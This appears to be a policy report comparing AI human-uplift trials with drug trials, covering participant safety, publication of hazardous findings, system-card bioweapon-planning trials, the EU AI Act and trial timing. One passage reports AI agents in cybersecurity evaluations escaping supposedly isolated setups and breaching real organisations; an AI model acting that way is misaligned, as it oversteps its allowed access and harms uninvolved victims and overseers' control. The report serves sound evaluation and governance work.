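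Publishing the results is a separate decision. In 2011, two teams made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board recommended removing key details from their papers, then reversed its advice in 2012 after seeing revised versions, and journals published both. An AI trial can create a similar problem by showing exactly where a model helps an attacker most. The laboratory trial's advisory board, rather than its ethics board, had to authorize publication. Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment, so reviewers should be able to remove methods and transcripts but not an unwelcome result. Qualified outsiders also need access to the details. Rodriguez and colleagues had to go through the beginners' notebooks to find out why so many had failed at the DNA task.

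AI agents create a third danger because they can act on outsiders during the test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. These tests had no human participants, but an agent working for a volunteer could also email a stranger or enter a real network.

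The victims had not consented, and an ethics board would not normally have to protect them as research participants. The rule from drug trials is a good starting point. One agent should run first, long enough to reveal a fault in the barriers, and a single unauthorized contact with the outside world should stop every other run. The table lists further safeguards for each danger.

| Danger | Before the test | During the test | Afterwards |
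|---|---|---|---|
| Participants learn hazardous skills | Use harmless stand-ins and unconnected tasks; screen recruits | Supervise the work; allow the AI system only on the study's devices | Keep transcripts and materials on site |
| Findings help attackers | Appoint outside reviewers and agree what they may remove | Limit who can read the transcripts | Publish the main result; share sensitive details only with vetted researchers |
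| AI agents reach outsiders | Use a separate network with fake accounts and targets; have an independent team try to break out | Monitor continuously; give one person the power to cut the connection | Tell victims promptly, repair the damage and publish an account |

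## From a result to a decision

When a trial of a new drug ends, a regulator decides what to allow based on the result, and has usually seen the trial plan before the first volunteer takes a dose. With a new AI model, the company that built it usually makes this decision.

### How a drug trial leads to permission

In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send its plan to the FDA, which has 30 days to object. In phase 1, researchers usually give the drug to 20 to 100 people to find out how much they can safely take. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. By the FDA's rough figures, 70% of drugs get past phase 1, 33% of those get past phase 2, and 25% to 30% of those get past phase 3, so about 6% get through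 all three.

Before phase 3, the company can ask the FDA to agree in writing that the planned trial could support approval. This agreement settles what would count as success before anyone knows the result. After the trial, FDA statisticians receive the data on individual patients and can do their own analysis.

Testing continues after approval because trials miss rare and slow harms, and because companies sometimes hide them. McCaslin and colleagues cite the painkiller Vioxx, whose maker, Merck, obscured worrying data for five years. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after a trial found that people taking it had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as those on a placebo. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order new studies of drugs already on sale.

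AI investigators could ask their questions in a similar order. A small study would check whether participants come to harm, a pilot would show whether uplift is plausible, a large trial would test it against a fixed pass mark, and monitoring would follow release. But a trial too small to show anything hurts a drug maker, which can't sell a drug until it shows that the drug works, whereas it helps an AI company, which can sell a model unless somebody finds a reason to hold it back. A drug also stays the same molecule throughout years of development, while an AI company may replace its model within months.

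### Who designs, pays for and judges the tests

| | Drug trial | Laboratory trial with beginners | Cyberattack trial | Claude Opus 4 trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by | Company, with comments from the regulator | Active Site, with help from AI companies' staff | RAND | Anthropic |
| Paid for by | Company | Outside funders, including an AI industry body | UK AI Security Institute | Anthropic |
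| Run by | Hospitals and contractors | Active Site | RAND | Anthropic and contractors |
| Release decided by | Regulator | Each AI company | Each AI company | Anthropic |

The main difference between AI testing and drug trials is that AI has no outside body that can demand the data and refuse permission. Drug companies, like AI companies, pay for their own trials.

Few AI companies run such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven companies, lists only one, by Anthropic. OpenAI published a trial in January 2024 in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on planning tasks related to biological threats, half of them with GPT-4. Accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The trial was research and was not used to decide a release.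 When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it relied on benchmarks and expert testers. It turned on its stricter biological safeguards as a precaution, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

### How one trial entered a release decision

A system card is a company's published report on a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, links a human trial to a decision unusually clearly. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans.

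The control group averaged 25%, people with Opus 4 averaged 63%, and people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. The uplift was 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Although Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, the company considered it too close to that threshold to rule out the danger. Expert testers and automated tests had also raised concerns.

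The company therefore released Opus 4 with stricter protections against misuse and theft, known as AI Safety Level 3, and released Sonnet 4 without them. *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (Perrigo) called this the first real test of the company's safety policy. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) starts from the statement in which Anthropic described the protections as "precautionary and provisional".

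The caution was sensible, because the trial was too small to show whether Opus 4's uplift was above or below 2.8 times. Anthropic gives each average with a margin (plus or minus 13 points for both Opus 4 and the control group) but does not define the margin next to the scores. The uplift could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.7 to 3.7 times if the margin is a standard deviation, and the range is much wider if it is a standard error.

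The upper mark had a more basic fault, which is that no model could have reached it. The control group scored 25%, so even a perfect score of 100% would have been an uplift of only four times, not the required five. The company's alternative mark was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two average scores, it could not have been reached either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. A regulator who read the plan beforehand, with pilot data on how the control group would score, might have caught this.

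### Trials in the system cards of 2026

The 2026 cards have more varied trials, often with doctorate-level participants, but the results decide less.

| Model | Participants | Result | Mark set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 12 biologists with the model, 6 with only the internet | Average of 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18 with the model | Fewer than 1.8 errors would be "notable" |
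| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Five teams of three, planning a biological catastrophe | No plan free of critical gaps | No number given |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, on a crop disease | Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs | No number given |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Five such pairs | Specialists slightly ahead | No number given |

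In the Mythos Preview trial, biologists without weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Any one critical error would have made the procedure fail. Anthropic reports that people with Mythos Preview did significantly better than those with only the internet. People with the previous model, Opus 4.6, had averaged 6.6 critical errors, more than the 5.6 for people with the older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the others had three. The extra day may explain the difference, but with only ten or so people in each group, models can easily end up in the wrong order by chance.

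Running alone as an agent, the model performed about as well as the biologists using it, with an average of 4.0 critical errors. For this task, the much cheaper test without people would have given nearly the same answer.

Anthropic concluded that it could not be confident whether Mythos Preview would significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, so it applied strong safeguards. It judged that the model fell short of a higher threshold for help with novel weapons. But it admitted that its judgements increasingly rest on subjective opinion, because the model had reached the top of many of its objectively scored tests.

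The crop-disease exercise gave the strongest sign that Mythos 5 might be near the higher threshold. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and Anthropic took the result as a sign that the model had erased the specialists' advantage. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because every pair had the model and nobody knows how far apart the specialists and generalists would have been without it. Generalists took the top two places, but that would happen one time in five if the two kinds of pair were equally good.

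Anthropic ran the exercise again in September with Mythos 5.1. The specialists did marginally better than the generalists, although Anthropic reports that graders could not reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart. Both results are consistent with AI narrowing the gap between the groups, but the exercise had no control arm of specialists and generalists working without the model, which would have tested this.

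The company also changed the higher threshold between April and June. In April, it covered a model that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make catastrophic novel weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview and many other models already met this description if it was read literally, and said it would probably revise the wording. By June, the threshold covered a model that could replace the scarce experts such a team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short, a decision "much less clear" than earlier ones, but still restricted the public version's help with advanced biology. Anthropic was open about the change, and the new wording may well be better, but a drug company can't redefine success on its own when its product is close to meeting the existing definition.

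The cards show companies adding safeguards before a trial has proved them necessary. This makes sense when safeguards are affordable and a mistake could be catastrophic. It also means that trials matter most when a company wants to remove a safeguard or justify not adding one, which would require far larger trials than these.

### How far outsiders could check

Outsiders can check little of this. McCaslin and colleagues cite the Opus 4 trial as a valuable test that is less useful if nobody else can examine its method. Of the 16 studies Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, nine had been published and four were under review, but the practitioners did not expect to publish the other three because of commercial or security concerns. One interviewee said investigators can secure the right to publish in their contract, but this depends on their bargaining power with the company that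 supplies the model.

The version tested may not be the version released, either. Human trials take longer than automated tests, so Anthropic used an earlier version of Mythos Preview for its human trials. It also used an earlier version of Mythos 5 in the trial on biological catastrophes, though not in the crop-disease exercise. Anthropic expected the dangerous abilities of this earlier version to be broadly similar to those of the final one but had not compared the two directly.

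Three reporting requirements from medical trials could help. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds 14 items to the checklist that medical journals use for randomized trials. Investigators must report, for example, the version of the AI system and how people interacted with it. The original checklist also requires them to account for everyone who joined, including people who dropped out. By contrast, Anthropic gave group sizes for Opus 4 only as "8–10".

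McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM, a standard for chemical and biological tests, with 23 experts. It covers the link between a test and a decision, which a medical checklist can leave to the regulator. Under STREAM, a company should state which results would count as evidence for or against a dangerous capability, what would prove its conclusion wrong, how long it had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed. The standard gives only preliminary guidance on uplift studies, but most of its items apply to them too.

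The account of the Opus 4 trial does well against the STREAM checklist in stating the marks and naming the grading firm. It leaves out an example of a plan with its grade, the number of graders, and how often they agreed.

Some details could help an attacker, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies share those details with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. Anthropic did part of this by sharing its complete assessment of Opus 4 with outside evaluation partners. If it also published a statement from one of them, readers would know whether the withheld details support the conclusion.

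*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines, the only set of the three written specifically for trials of AI access in any field. They cover problems the other two sets mostly miss, such as unauthorized AI use in the control arm and models that change during a trial. Because outsiders can't inspect most commercial models, the paper also emphasizes keeping prompts, logs and records of settings. It cites evidence that about a quarter of articles contain significant coding errors even in fields that require researchers to share data and code, which is a good reason to let others rerun an analysis.

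All three standards are voluntary unless a journal, funder or regulator requires them. Good reporting also doesn't make a weak trial stronger. STREAM explicitly grades the report and not the test, so a company could describe a ten-person trial perfectly and still have learned very little from it.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act does not require a human trial before a company releases a general-purpose model. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter lists human uplift studies, benchmarks, red teaming and simulations as examples of evaluation methods. A company can therefore follow the code without running an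 uplift study if its other methods suit the risk.

The code does make checking easier. Companies that sign it must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks, normally by the time they release the model, and must use independent outside evaluators unless an exception applies. The companies publish only a summary of the report, and only where necessary. The AI Office can ask for more information and, since August 2026, the Commission can fine providers that break the rules. This is closer to drug regulation than anything before it, but companies still don't need permission to release a model.

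Paskov and colleagues note that California and New York have passed laws that require public reporting of safety evaluations. Requiring reporting is different from requiring a particular kind of test. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both California's law and the EU code.

Articles 57 to 61 of the AI Act cover tests in real-world conditions and sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision.

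| Article | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| 57 | Every member state must have a sandbox or share one. Companies follow an agreed plan and receive a report at the end. They avoid fines if they follow the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith, but remain liable for damage. |
| 58 | Sets out common rules for running sandboxes, which are generally free for small companies. |
| 59 | Lets some projects of public interest reuse personal data inside a sandbox, under strict conditions. |
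| 60 | Sets the conditions for testing high-risk systems in the real world outside a sandbox. Tests last up to six months, with one possible extension of six months, and companies must register them and report serious incidents. |
| 61 | Participants must learn the test's purpose, its length and their rights, including how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They receive a copy of their consent. |

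Article 60 comes closest to the drug regime because a regulator sees the plan before testing starts. But if the regulator does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law requires explicit permission.

These provisions do not cover most of the trials that matter for dangerous capabilities. The act defines real-world testing as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment, and it largely exempts other testing before a product goes on sale. An employer that tests a CV-screening tool on real applicants may therefore need an approved plan, while a company that tests whether its unreleased model helps 150 people plan an attack does not need one.

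Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review. In its original proposal for the amendments, the Commission also sought to extend Article 60 to AI in regulated products, such as machinery, and to let the AI Office run its own sandbox. Neither change would require human trials of general-purpose models.

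The United Kingdom has no general AI law of this kind, but its medicines regulator, the MHRA, has run a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock since 2024. The first group of products included a Philips tool that drafts the summary of a radiology report and a language model that answers clinicians' questions from medical guidelines. The regulator works with the companies and the National Health Service to find out what evidence such products need, for example on invented answers or changes in performance after release. Companies in the Airlock still need approval through the ordinary process for medical devices. The Airlock mainly helps the regulator find gaps in its rules before many similar products arrive.

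### Trials every six months

Even a regulator with full powers would struggle with the timing. Companies typically plan to release a model days or a few weeks after finishing it, according to METR, but a trial can take months. Four frontier models came out during the laboratory trial with beginners. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic alone published system cards for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

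METR's account of the laboratory trial proposes a compromise in which companies continue to run quick benchmarks on every model, and independent teams run a large human trial about every six months to check what the benchmarks mean. Suppose a model that scores 60 on a biology benchmark raises beginners' success rate by five percentage points in a January trial, and one that scores 75 raises it by 12 in July. A company whose new model scores 80 in October could estimate an uplift of about 14 percentage points without waiting for the next trial.

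This works only if a company can reverse a release. When users reach a model through a company's servers, the company can tighten the safeguards after a worrying trial. METR argues that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable in that case if misuse is unlikely. The argument fails for models that anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies, and when the possible harm before the next trial is too great. Developers of downloadable models would need the trial before release, or at least a trial of an equally or more capable model.

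A release can be harder to reverse than it looks, because tightening the safeguards on the public version would not affect a stolen copy. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model.

The link between benchmark scores and how well people do with a model may also be too weak to use. Two trials a year give two data points, which can't show whether the relationship is a straight line or rises sharply at some level. Bean and colleagues found that models' exam scores barely predicted how well people did with them. Once models reach the top of a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish the next model from the last, so investigators would have to replace it and start again. Regular trials would at least reveal when a benchmark had stopped predicting how people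 do, which companies that use only benchmarks might not notice.

METR also suggests a continuous trial, in which investigators keep recruiting and add new models as they appear. A precedent from medicine is the RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments, which British researchers started in March 2020. It compared several drugs with one shared control group and added or dropped drugs along the way. In about 100 days, it showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives among seriously ill patients. An AI version could save most of the set-up time by keeping its laboratory, staff and approvals in place. It would still have to compare people using each new model with control participants recruited in the same weeks.

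Safeguards take months to build, so METR advises companies to develop and test them before a trial shows they are needed, and to decide in advance which result would make them compulsory. Otherwise a company that learns of a danger in June might not have safeguards ready until autumn.

Not every model needs its own trial. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the result would be unlikely to change its assessment. That is reasonable for one model, but small capability gains could add up unnoticed over several models. A rule requiring a new trial once the total gain since the last trial reaches a fixed threshold would prevent this.

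### Why a result ages

A trial result goes out of date because later models may give better advice, other people build tools around them, and users become more skilled. If a trial shows that a model gives beginners dangerous help, later models of the same kind will probably do so too unless their safeguards improve. A finding of no such help is less durable because the next model can overturn it. It should therefore have an expiry date, and lapse sooner if a much more capable model appears.

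The baseline can also change over time. If the internet that a control group uses fills up with AI-written advice, measured uplift will fall even though an attacker can do more than before. Anthropic tries to avoid this by judging uplift against the fixed baseline of what people could do with the tools of 2023. A control group recruited in 2026 can't fully recreate that baseline, so the judgement depends partly on experts' memories of what used to be difficult.

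### Why average beginners do not show the worst case

An average can hide a small group that benefits greatly. Suppose AI makes no difference to 98% of beginners but raises the success rate of the other 2% from 10% to 60%. The average uplift is one percentage point. A trial with 77 people in the AI arm would include one or two of this group and would probably see no more than one extra success, which nobody could distinguish from chance. But if 1,000 beginners tried to misuse the model, about ten more would succeed than without it.

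A beginner working alone also lacks skills that a team of attackers could combine. Anthropic reports that getting the best scientific work out of its models still takes scientific skill, skill with AI and repeated attempts, so it sensibly pairs biologists with AI experts in its trials. These trials come closer to the worst case than a trial with 153 beginners does, but they are too small to measure how much the AI adds.

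Investigators can do both in stages. After a large trial, they could invite the most successful participants from each arm to continue for several more weeks, giving those with AI access expert help in using it. They should also report the best attempts as well as the average, since an attacker needs only one good plan. In the Mythos Preview trial, the best protocol had two critical errors, less than half the average of 4.3. The best protocol from people with Opus 4.6 also had two, so the newer model improved the average but not the best attempt. Such comparisons need arms of similar size, because the best of 100 attempts will usually beat the best of ten even if the AI system is no better.
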